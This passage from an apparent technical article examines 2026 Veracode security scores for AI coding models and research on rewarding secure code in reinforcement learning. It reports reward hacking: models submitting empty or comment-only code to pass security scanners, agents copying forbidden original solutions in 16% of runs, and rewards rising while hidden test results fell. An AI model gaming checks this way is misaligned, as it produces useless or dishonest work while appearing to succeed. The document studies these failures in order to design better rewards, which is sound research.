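OpenAI's next models did not keep the improvement, which suggests that the company had not found a dependable way to train for secure code. In the spring of 2026, Veracode found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored within the margin of error of GPT-4.1, which had scored 59% in October. Google's Gemini 3 did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 but stayed between 55% and 60%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did not improve on earlier versions. Veracode still described OpenAI's reasoning models as an exception, but the 70% to 72% it gave for them was the October result.

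GPT-5's successors may have done worse for several reasons. Developers can set how much these models reason, and Veracode did not say which setting it used. If it tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with little or no reasoning, their scores should resemble those of gpt-5-chat or GPT-4.1. Later training for other goals may have weakened whatever habit helped GPT-5. Chance may also explain much of the difference, because a fall from 70% to 59% is only about nine tasks.

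The fall makes it less likely that OpenAI had made secure code a lasting aim of its training, and more likely that the October gain was partly a side effect of something else. The evidence is thin without exact scores and settings.

### The higher scores of October 2026

Veracode called the October 2026 average of 62% the first meaningful gain since 2025. The round covered 18 models, according to Vonk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%, and the lowest scores were between 44% and 50%.

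Veracode called GPT-5.5's score of 73% in the summer of 2026 a record that broke "the previous high of 68%". But GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% a year earlier, and Veracode had described that as the highest score to date. The new record is one point higher, which is less than one of the 80 tasks. A model that passes 58 tasks scores exactly 72.5%, so the two figures could be different roundings of the same result.

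Anthropic's models provide better evidence of a real improvement. In October 2025, Veracode's scores for six Claude models ranged from 49% to 53%: 51% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, 53% for Sonnet 4, 50% for Opus 4, 49% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October 2026. The score rose by 24 points, or about 19 tasks, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, well beyond the margin of error.

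OpenAI made less progress over the same year. Its scores fell from 70% for GPT-5 to about 59% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then rose to 68% for GPT-5.5 and 73% for GPT-6-Sol. The rise in the October 2026 average may therefore partly reflect Anthropic, and perhaps other companies, catching up with OpenAI's scores from a year earlier.

### How much of the rise comes from different models

Vonk, who uses Opus 5.5 to build the site that carries the article, read the results closely because that model scored highest. One objection is that Veracode averaged 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the increase describes the field and does not show that the same models improved.

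Veracode's choice of models can change the average score considerably. In October 2025, OpenAI's ten models averaged nine points more than the other ten. Veracode could therefore produce a six-point rise between rounds just by including more models from whichever company was ahead, even if no model improved.

Veracode must have dropped some of July's models from the October 2026 set, or obtained different scores when it tested them again. If it had only added seven models to July's eleven, those seven would have had to average nearly 72% to bring the overall average to 62.1%. At least one of the seven would have scored 44%, because that was October's lowest score and no model scored below 50% in July. The other six would then have had to average about 76%, but no model scored above 73%.

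The lists from each round give a clearer picture than Veracode's headlines. The 20 models of October 2025 averaged 56.6%, almost the same as the 56% reported in July 2026. So the average for recent models hardly changed for nine months and then rose by about six points. GPT-5's early success had little effect on the average because most other companies' models were still close to 50%.

### Why the results by flaw look so flat

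Vonk also objects that the scores for the four flaws are too low to average 62% and changed too little to explain a six-point rise. The score for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, but only a quarter of the tasks test for that flaw, so the increase adds 0.75 points to the overall score. The changes in all four flaws together add about 1.2 points. Vonk could not fully reconcile the figures.

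The discrepancy mostly disappears if the results by flaw cover every model Veracode has tested, as they probably did in July. Veracode had tested more than 150 models by the spring and added 11 in the summer, for a total of at least 161. If the 18 models of October 2026 were all new, they brought the total to 179. The average pass rate of the new models, x, then follows from the old and new averages:

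179 × new average = 161 × old average + 18 × x

For cross-site scripting, x is (179 × 18 − 161 × 15) / 18, or about 45%. The same calculation for each flaw gives these estimates:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 | Estimate for the 18 new models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% | 91% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% | 90% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% | 18% |
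| Mean of the four | 49.3% | 50.4% | 61% |

The estimates average 61%, close to the 62.1% that Vonk calculated from the individual scores, which is good evidence that the results by flaw include older models. The estimates are rough, though. Veracode rounded the July figures to whole numbers, which alone could shift each estimate by four or five points. There may also be more than 161 older models, and Veracode may have tested some of the 18 before.

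Even so, the 18 newest models probably passed nearly half of the cross-site scripting tasks, whereas the reported rise from 15% to 18% would lead a reader to conclude that new models still fail more than four times in five. Log injection improved much less, if at all, since 18% is only slightly more than rounding could produce from a rate of 12% or 13%.

The 73% scores are consistent with this pattern. Vonk could not find the October round's task count in Veracode's blog post or press release, but if the round used the same 80 tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol each passed at least 46% of the harder 40. Success on the cross-site scripting tasks alone would be enough to reach that share.

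### Possible causes

Vonk reports that Veracode credits the improvement on cross-site scripting to pattern recognition. Modern web frameworks neutralise text by default, so a model that has seen enough recent code will choose the safe method more often. A model can learn this from examples even if no reward in its training depends on security.

Chris Wysopal of Veracode told the technology site TechTarget, in Vonk's paraphrase, that a model has to recognise user input and trace where it goes, and that the gains on cross-site scripting don't yet prove models can do this. Veracode's tasks could hardly prove it, since each covers only a single function.

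Vonk's own site shows what following the data involves. People join its waiting list by entering an email address. When a sign-up fails, the program logs an error message but never the address, and the address has already passed a check that rejects spaces and line breaks. An attacker therefore can't use the address to forge a log entry. Vonk could be sure of this only after following the address through the program.

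Log injection scores have stayed flat, so most AI companies have probably not trained their models for Veracode's test. Veracode named its four flaws in July 2025, and a company that wanted a higher score could have trained its model to strip line breaks from everything it logs. If many companies had done so, the newest models would pass far more than 18% of the log injection tasks. The rise on cross-site scripting is therefore more credible as a real change in how models write web pages, although companies may still have done more general security training.

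Reasoning is still a plausible contributor, since reasoning models also averaged five points more than others in July 2026. Size may also contribute, since large models averaged 55% and small ones 51% in October 2026. Veracode treated this as the first real advantage for larger models. But newer models may be both larger and better trained, so the difference does not show that size itself makes code more secure.

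Each of these causes could raise security scores even if models were still rewarded for working code regardless of its security. A model might write safer web pages because it had seen newer examples, or because it had learned to check its work in order to pass functional tests. The two rises therefore refute only the strongest version of the claim, that nothing in training makes code more secure. Outsiders can't tell whether AI companies have begun to reward security without details of how GPT-5 and Opus 5.5 were trained.

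A higher score on Veracode's tasks may also be weak evidence of how securely a model writes other kinds of code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both near the top of Veracode's summer leaderboard. Lagonsin reports that Kabanov tested them and two other models in the same month, and that none of the four scored above 36% for answers that were both working and secure.

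## Training with a security reward

Functional tests can give secure and insecure versions of the user lookup the same score. The obvious remedy is to also check each answer for vulnerabilities and add the result to the reward. Several research groups have trained models this way since 2025. Their main difficulty is that a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a security reward can teach a model to write useless code.

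### Adding a scanner's score to the test results

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a simple weighted sum:

R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec

R_func measures whether the code works. R_sec is a score between 0 and 1 based on the findings of Bandit, a free scanner that looks for risky patterns in Python code.

The eight attempts at the user lookup again include five with concatenation and three with a parameterised query. All eight pass the functional tests, so R_func is 1 for each, and with functional tests alone every advantage was 0. If Bandit flags the concatenated queries and their R_sec drops to 0, they get a reward of 0.6 and the parameterised ones get 1.0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so under GRPO each concatenated attempt gets an advantage of about −0.77 and each parameterised attempt about +1.29.

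The size of the security weight makes no difference in this group because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. The weight matters when secure code fails the functional tests more often than insecure code. Suppose one parameterised attempt is missing its comma and fails. It earns only the 0.4 for security, which gives it an advantage of −1.39. The two correct parameterised attempts get +1.64 each, and the concatenated ones get −0.38 each. The parameterised attempts receive +1.89 in total, compared with −1.89 from functional tests alone.

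More generally, let w be the weight on security, and let p and q again be the probabilities that secure and insecure attempts pass the functional tests. Secure attempts earn more on average if

w / (1 − w) > q − p

With w = 0.4, the left side is 0.67, so the reward favours secure code unless insecure attempts pass the tests at least 67 percentage points more often than secure ones, which would be an extreme gap.

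Sijwali and Saha's pilot could not show this effect. They trained DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on programming-contest problems, then tested four versions of it on 20 new problems each. Bandit found no security problems in any answer, even those from a baseline that had never received a security reward. If the answers during training were equally clean, the security term added 0.4 to every reward and could not have steered the model toward more secure answers. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that the security term did not distinguish the models in this test.

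Contest problems are poorly suited to teaching security because a typical solution reads some numbers and prints a result, with no database or web page to attack. Most of the answers also didn't work. The baseline failed every test but still averaged a combined reward of 0.40, all of it from the security term. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20 problems but passed at least one test on only one problem.

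Because so few answers passed any tests, Sijwali and Saha gave partial credit during training. R_func is 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. Partial credit helps a weak model make progress, but a program that runs, prints nothing and has an R_sec of 1 earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, which is more than the 0.6 for a program that passes every test but has an R_sec of 0.

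### Combining a static analyser with unit tests

Yao and colleagues chose training tasks in which vulnerabilities are common. They tested functional rewards alone as a comparison for a combined reward called REAL. Training with only functional rewards nearly eliminated secure answers on the SafeSQL tasks.

REAL's static analyser first rewrites a program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes values easier to trace. It reports a vulnerability if user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database call, without a safeguard like a parameterised query. The security score is 1 if the analyser finds no vulnerabilities and 0 otherwise. REAL averages this score with the share of unit tests passed, and gives −1 to code that doesn't run.

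Yao and colleagues compared this reward with each of its halves, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate safe solutions written in advance. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Training | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 88% | 59% | 30% | 39% | 11% |
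| Unit tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Analyser only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 34% | 84% | 29% |
| REAL | 86% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 62% |
| Imitating safe solutions | 81% | 89% | 73% | 87% | 51% | 46% |

On SafeSQL, the number of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 50 to 73 out of 85. REAL scored only one or two points lower on functional correctness than training on unit tests alone. Fine-tuning produced more working code on SecCodePLT+, but much of it was insecure. The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) did slightly better on SecCodePLT+ with fine-tuning, where 46% of its answers both worked and were secure, than with REAL (40%). Yao and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, since reinforcement learning often needs a reasonably strong starting model.

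The researchers also followed one SafeSQL task through training. The model first misread the request and wrote a concatenated query. It then switched to a parameterised query that still returned the wrong rows, and only later got the logic right. The security score levelled off earlier than the functional score. For SQL injection at least, the safe pattern seems easier to learn than the rest of the task, perhaps because the same fix works every time.

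The analyser that gave REAL's training rewards also scored the finished models, which is a serious weakness in the security results. A result of 100% means the analyser found nothing in 85 answers from a model trained on its rewards. The unit tests make the functional results more trustworthy, but they can't reveal a vulnerability that the analyser misses. When Le and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on REAL's reward and scored it with separate tests, the model's reward kept rising after its test results had begun to fall.

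### Code that is secure because it does nothing

When Yao and colleagues used the analyser's score as the only reward in early experiments, the model learned to submit empty code or only comments, so they added unit tests to the reward. They saw the same tendency on general programming problems when they rewarded the smallest model for maintainability alone. It passed the maintainability check on 99.8% of the problems, but its functional pass rate fell from 20% to 4%.

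Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, had the problem with a different scanner, Amazon's CodeGuru. Their models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure.'" The team then gave the full reward of 1 only to answers that contained code and passed the scan, 0.8 to refusals without code, and 0 to vulnerable code. They still rewarded refusals because they also wanted the model to turn down requests for malicious software.

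A reward of 0.8 for refusing still gives the model a strong incentive to refuse. On any task where it writes secure code in less than 80% of its attempts, its average reward for writing code is below 0.8, so refusing scores higher. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added both coding problems with functional tests and harmless security questions on which refusing earned no reward. They report that the finished model refused fewer harmless requests and wrote working code about as well as before.

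Code that does not work can also inflate the results of methods that do not use reinforcement learning. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited three earlier methods. Two train a model or an add-on to it, and the third rewrites the request. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs counted as secure did not work.

Unit tests reduce the problem but don't always remove it. Suppose a model fills the gap in the user lookup with `return []`. The function passes the test for a user who doesn't exist and fails the one for user 2, so half of its tests pass. The analyser finds no vulnerability, so REAL's average gives the function 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a concatenated query that passes both tests. The empty-list function also passes the SQL injection test, because it returns no rows to an attacker.

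A working parameterised query would earn 1.0, so the do-nothing function is never the best answer. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model produces. If none of the eight attempts at a task is both working and secure, training would favour the do-nothing function over the insecure one. Requiring an answer to pass every functional test before it earns anything for security would prevent this, but would leave weak models very little to learn from.

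### Rewarding small, secure changes

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, a system that addresses the problem without unit tests. Its developers trained models on about 24,000 synthetic tasks covering 24 CWE entries and five programming languages. Writing good tests for that many tasks would have been expensive, so they used a model's earlier answer as a rough guide to what working code should look like.

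Before training, the model answers each task once, and this answer becomes the reference. During training, the reward for a new answer depends on four measurements:

- Format is 1 if the answer is inside a marked code block and 0 otherwise.
- Security is 2 if a trained AI detector judges the code free of the targeted vulnerability and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 if the answer has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the reference. It is −0.5 for somewhat shorter code, and −2 if the code is less than half as long as the reference or more than 50% longer.
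- Similarity is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference's syntactic structure the answer keeps, ignoring the names of variables and functions.

The total reward is

R = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The last part is the interaction term. It gives a large bonus to secure code of roughly the expected length and structure, and a large penalty to code that is secure but has a very different length. It vanishes for insecure code, whose security score is 0. Suppose the reference for the user lookup is a six-line function with a concatenated query. The table shows the rewards for four possible answers, with plausible values for similarity:

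| Answer | Security | Length | Similarity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same six lines | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Parameterised query, six lines | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Only `return []`, two lines | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| Parameterised query with extra checks, ten lines | 2 | −2 | 0.9 | −6.6 |

The do-nothing function now earns much less than the insecure original. But the careful ten-line version earns even less, because its high similarity multiplies a negative number. An insecure ten-line answer would earn −1, so at that length insecure code earns more than secure code. Short functions are most at risk, because a five-line function can gain only two lines before the penalty applies. The developers chose the limits to leave room for security fixes, which usually add code.

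The reward also doesn't measure whether the code works. A parameterised query that searches the wrong column would score nearly 7.8 because it has the right length and structure.

### How accurate the detector is

SecCoderX's detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers took known vulnerabilities from real projects and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write an analysis of each piece of code. They trained the detector to imitate these analyses, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. For each answer, the detector receives the code and the CWE entry that the task targets, so it only has to check for that weakness, which is easier than searching for any possible flaw.

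Across four detection benchmarks, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of its alarms were correct. It scored 67.9 on a measure that combines the two rates, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at 66.3. But if half of the samples were vulnerable, these rates imply that it also flagged more than half of the safe ones.

Such a noisy detector can still be useful for training. By the same estimate, about 44% of secure answers would receive the security reward, compared with 19% of insecure ones, so secure code would earn more on average over thousands of attempts. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones, because training would strengthen any habit that the detector wrongly accepts.

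### SecCoderX's results

The developers tested three models on two security benchmarks. They compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on secure examples, and ProSec, which trains it to prefer fixed code over vulnerable code. They also measured general programming ability on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder:

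| Training | Secure | Functional score | Combined score | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% | 54.2% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% | 67.5% |

The combined score gives a secure answer credit in proportion to how well it works and gives an insecure answer zero. The SecCoderX paper reports a gain of about 10%, which is a relative increase; the absolute increase is 3.4 percentage points. On CWEval, the benchmark with real functional and security tests, the score rose only 1.4 points. It rose more on CyberSecEval, where another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the code worked. SecCoderX's developers checked 50 of the model's verdicts by hand and found most of them correct.

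SecCoderX's clearest advantage is avoiding the heavy loss of functionality seen with the other two methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProSec, because SecCoderX's developers had to train this version of ProSec themselves, using data prepared for a different model, CodeLlama. On CodeLlama, SafeCoder produced slightly more secure code than SecCoderX and scored higher on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but it still lost functionality on the security tasks.

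The developers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the detector's score undid nearly all of the security improvement, and removing the length term did almost as much damage. Removing the similarity term lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but raised the combined score by 0.5, so the term seems to protect working code but prevent some security fixes.

A larger model without this training did better than the trained one. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder had a combined score of 41.8%, and GPT-4.1 reached 55.0%. Both did better mostly because they wrote working code more often. Only 53% of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers were secure, about the same as for SecCoderX.

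### Rewarding the lines that matter

SecureCodeRL, REAL, PurpCode and SecCoderX each give a single score to a whole answer. Training can therefore make a parameterised query less likely because the same answer has a forgotten comma, or make unrelated mistakes more likely because they appear alongside a secure query.

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), Quan, Li and colleagues tried to solve this by rewarding individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. A second model, the teacher, marks the tokens that make up a security measure, and each one gets a small bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it spreads a penalty over the whole answer. In the lookup, the placeholder and the separate value could get the bonus even if the function failed for another reason.

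Quan and colleagues measured Func-Sec@1, the share of tasks in which a single attempt passes both the functional and the security tests. On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, their method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 28.9% to 38.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 26.9%. On Python tasks, the score rose from 45.0% to 54.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The C and C++ percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, so the gain there was probably five tasks. The method also depends heavily on the teacher, which must find the exact tokens that make code secure as well as judge the whole answer.

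### Coverage and model size

A model trained on a security reward learns to avoid only the vulnerabilities that appear in its training tasks and that its checker can detect. Yao and colleagues' analyser covers 18 CWE entries, Quan and colleagues' data covers 14, and SecCoderX's tasks cover 24, out of the 943 that Liu and colleagues count in the catalogue. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to extend their coverage. SecCoderX's developers argue that a trained detector can cover types of flaw that scanners don't support. Liu and colleagues reached 90 entries by collecting vulnerable code from several sources and generating more for scanner rules that had few examples, but their reward was still limited to flaws that the CodeGuru scanner's rules detect.

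PurpCode is also the largest of these models, at 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that it was safer than OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although their definition of safety includes refusing to help attackers. A 14-billion-parameter version did less well when SecCoderX's developers tested it on five languages. It wrote secure code slightly more often than the Qwen coding model of the same size (55.5% against 53.1%), but its functional score was lower (50.5% against 68.0%). PurpCode's security training focused on Python, which may explain part of the weaker result.

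The 2026 experiments used smaller models than the commercial ones Veracode tests, from 1.3 billion parameters for Sijwali and Saha to about 7 billion for SecCoderX and Quan and colleagues, so it is uncertain how much a security reward would improve the commercial models. SecCoderX's developers believe that models already know how to write secure code and that a suitable reward brings this knowledge out. If so, larger models should benefit too, since they probably know more. REAL's results improved with size, but mostly between the two smaller models. On SecCodePLT+, the share of answers that both worked and were secure was 40% at 0.5 billion parameters, 60% at 3 billion and 62% at 7 billion.

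A stronger model might also be better at finding answers that satisfy a weak checker. SecCoderX's detector is slightly larger than the models it was used to train, but it would be far smaller than a leading commercial model. Such a model could learn to exploit detector errors that a 7-billion-parameter model never discovers.

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides training tasks that are closer to commercial use. Its 679 tasks come from real vulnerability fixes in 344 software projects and cover 177 CWE entries, and each task has functional and security tests. The researchers collected solutions from a stronger model, kept those that passed both kinds of test, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. They have not yet used the tests as rewards.

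On the 186 tasks of SusVibes, this model's working solutions rose from 24 to 52, and the number that were also secure rose from 4 to 11. The secure share of its working solutions rose from 17% to 21%, so most of the benefit was in getting the code to work. That share was 25% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes copy the original solution instead of writing their own, which would matter if companies used such tests as rewards for capable coding agents. They let 26 combinations of agents and models work on SusVibes with access to the projects' saved history and the internet. In 16% of 5,174 runs, the agent found and used the original solution, although its instructions forbade this. Hiding only the relevant parts of the history did not stop the copying, so they removed the entire history from their training tasks.

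## Comparing security checks as training and repair signals

An AI company that wants to reward secure code has to choose a check, and REAL, PurpCode and SecCoderX each use a different one. In October 2026, Le and colleagues compared several checks directly. They optimised models against each check, then scored the resulting code with tests hidden from both the models and the checks. If a check is a good proxy for security, the hidden test results should improve along with the check's results. In proxy overoptimisation, the proxy's score keeps rising while progress on the real goal stalls or reverses.

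One of the checks was their own system, FALCON, which attacks a program and judges what happens when it runs.

### How FALCON tests a program

FALCON uses a language model, the attacker, to write short scripts called probes. Each probe calls one function with hostile input or in an environment prepared for an attack. The attacker only has to try varied attacks. It does not predict the correct output or decide whether the function is secure.

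FALCON runs each probe in a sandbox, where the program can do no damage, and records a trace. The trace includes the input, the returned value, any errors, security-relevant actions such as database commands, and the functions that performed them. In Veracode's user lookup task, a probe might pass an ID that contains database code. The trace would show that text inside the database command if the query was concatenated, or as a separate value if it was parameterised.

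Some probes produce misleading evidence. A probe might replace the lookup function with its own version, or read a secret file itself and then report a leak. A filter discards probes that redefine the function under attack or perform the dangerous operation themselves. After the run, it checks the trace to confirm that the suspicious behaviour came from the function under attack. On SusVibes, the filter discarded 11% of 24,515 probes.

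A verifier then judges the remaining traces in three stages:

1. It looks for crashes caused by memory errors.
2. It applies 21 fixed rules, each of which looks for visible evidence of a flaw, such as a forged line in a log. Le and colleagues based the rules on CWE entries and did not consult the benchmark's tests.
3. A language model judges any traces that are still undecided. It receives the trace and the task description but not the source code.

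If a trace shows a violation, the coding model receives the probe's input, the trace and the reason for the verdict, and tries to repair its code.

### Judging a run and judging source code

A model judging source code has to work out how the program would behave on any input an attacker might choose. In the user lookup example, it must consider what an ID can contain, whether earlier code rejects dangerous text, and how the database library handles the rest. A trace shows one input and its effects, so the model only has to decide whether those effects break a security requirement.

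Le and colleagues compared how accurately models judge traces and source code, using inputs from CWEval, whose tests supply the correct verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time on traces and 61% on source code. Two other models were also more accurate on traces, by 16 and 18 percentage points.

The kinds of error a security check makes matter as well as its overall accuracy. The table applies the published error rates to 100 hypothetical programs, 40 of them insecure. It includes CodeQL, a widely used static analyser from GitHub.

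| Check | Insecure programs flagged, out of 40 | Secure programs flagged, out of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 judging source code | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 judging traces | 40 | 14 |
| FALCON's first two stages | 39 | 1 |

More than half of GPT-5.2's alarms about source code would be false. FALCON's fixed rules would make fewer errors than GPT-5.2, even when GPT-5.2 is given traces, so most of the system's accuracy does not depend on a language model's judgement.

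These figures favour the trace-based checks because CWEval supplied the attacks. In practice, the attacker must find an input that exposes the flaw. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own solutions to CWEval's tasks, FALCON found a violation in 20% of tasks with one probe per task and in 40% when allowed 10 to 20 probes. With a weaker attacker, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it found violations in at most 17% of tasks. A secure verdict means only that none of the probes exposed a flaw, which Le and colleagues list as FALCON's first limitation.

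### Five rounds of repair

Le and colleagues used CWEval's tests as the hidden measure in the repair experiment. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWE entries. Its security tests run the code and check the outcome, for example whether a hostile input makes the program run for too long. For each task, Peng and colleagues also wrote one secure solution and at least one working but insecure solution, to confirm that the tests can tell them apart.

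GPT-5.4-mini wrote a solution to each task and revised it over five rounds, using feedback from one of four checks:

- FALCON
- CodeQL
- a model that judged the source code against a list of security criteria
- a model that wrote complete security tests, including the expected outputs

The table compares the progress each check reported with the change in Func-Sec@1 on the hidden tests:

| Check | Improvement by its own verdicts | Change in Func-Sec@1 |
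| --- | --- | --- |
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Model judging source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written security tests | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, Func-Sec@1 rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, or from 73 tasks to 103. Of the 30 extra tasks, 24 were solved by the second round. The result changed by eight tasks with CodeQL and two with the model-written tests, so chance could account for much of either change.

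The model that judged source code affected the results, but the gains and losses cancelled out. By the last round, GPT-5.4-mini passed six more tasks in Python, four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go. False alarms are a likely cause of the losses, since they lead the coding model to rewrite secure code and perhaps break it. Model-written tests carry a similar risk, because a correct program fails a test whose expected output is wrong, and the coding model may then change the program to match the mistake.

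The hidden score rose slightly more than CodeQL's own, so CodeQL's result is not an example of overoptimisation. CodeQL's main weakness was finding too few flaws. In the example of 100 programs, repairing everything it flagged would fix at most 13 of the 40 insecure ones.

Peng and colleagues describe a CodeQL rule for detecting unsafe ways of checking a web address. It catches two unsafe versions of a function, misses two others that differ only slightly, and wrongly flags a safe one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison on code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

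FALCON had some advantages in this experiment. Like the hidden tests, it runs code on hostile inputs, so it was likely to detect the same problems. It also gave the coding model a concrete failure, so some of the benefit may come from better explanations, not just more accurate verdicts. Even so, on a second benchmark, SecCodeBench-V2, whose tasks come mostly from real vulnerabilities, it improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models tested by 22.5 to 24 points.

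### Alarms that disappear while flaws remain

Although CodeQL produced a modest but real gain, the number of remaining alarms is not a safe measure of progress. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave three open models feedback from two other scanners, Bandit and Semgrep. In the two methods they designed, Semgrep ran each time the model finished a line. If it raised an alarm, the model went back and rewrote that part of the code with the warning in view.

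RiskyPy is a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because scanners flag typical solutions. Four scanner-based methods were tested on it with each model. In all 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked and triggered no scanner warnings rose significantly, by 12 to 48 points. A separate security check confirmed a significant gain in only two of the 12.

For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, one method raised the share of working programs without alarms from 10% to 57%. By the separate check, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model did almost as well, at 63.5%, when it criticised and revised its own code without a scanner.

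The separate check was a language model judging source code, the kind of judge that performed poorly in Le and colleagues' experiments. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66%, and the model's labels matched each expert's slightly more often. The result of two in 12 is therefore approximate.

Benchmarks with real security tests support the same conclusion. On SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those failures. None of the scanner-based methods produced a significant gain on this benchmark.

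On a third benchmark, BaxBench, feedback from the scanner often broke the program. The tasks require a web server that accepts connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against the necessary setting. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, yet the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which cut off ordinary users as well as attackers. With one of the methods, attacks succeeded against 22% of DeepSeek's programs, down from 32%, but the share of programs that were both working and secure also fell, from 39% to 29%.

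### The same kinds of check as training rewards

A checker's mistakes can have wider effects in reinforcement learning than in repair, because repair changes one program at a time, while reinforcement learning changes the model and can affect everything it writes later. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on SecCodePLT+ with several security rewards. Half of each total reward came from unit tests and half from the security check. They measured Func-Sec@1 on held-out tasks with hidden functional and security tests.

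One security reward was REAL's static analyser. Another was a learned reward by Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*. SecCodePRM divides a program into blocks and gives each one a score r, the estimated probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable. Its developers labelled the training examples using vulnerability fixes, static analysers such as CodeQL, and human judgements. To score a whole program, SecCodePRM takes a weighted average in which block i has the weight

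w_i = exp(−r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / τ)

The setting τ controls how much weight the riskiest blocks get. If three blocks score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6, their ordinary average is 0.4. With τ = 0.5, the third block gets 91% of the weight and the program scores −0.46, so the two safe blocks do not outweigh the dangerous one.

Le and colleagues simplified FALCON for training. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote all the probes in advance, and the verifier used only its first two stages. An answer lost its security reward only if a trace showed a violation. The researchers preferred to miss some flaws because repeated false alarms could teach the model to write overcautious code that works less well. However, because the probes are fixed, a model could learn to withstand only those attacks.

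The table gives Func-Sec@1 after training. Each combined reward averages two security checks:

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON with one of the other two | 52.0% to 57.3% | 70.9% to 77.3% |

The training reward rose in every case. But when the smaller model trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its hidden test results eventually fell while its reward kept rising. This is the study's clearest evidence of overoptimisation, and it comes from three training runs per reward.

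Combining REAL with SecCodePRM did not help, perhaps because both examine the text of the code and miss some of the same flaws. Adding FALCON helped, probably because code that exploits a weakness in one of those checks must also withstand attacks when it runs. The combinations with FALCON also did better than FALCON alone, so the text-based checks contributed useful information.

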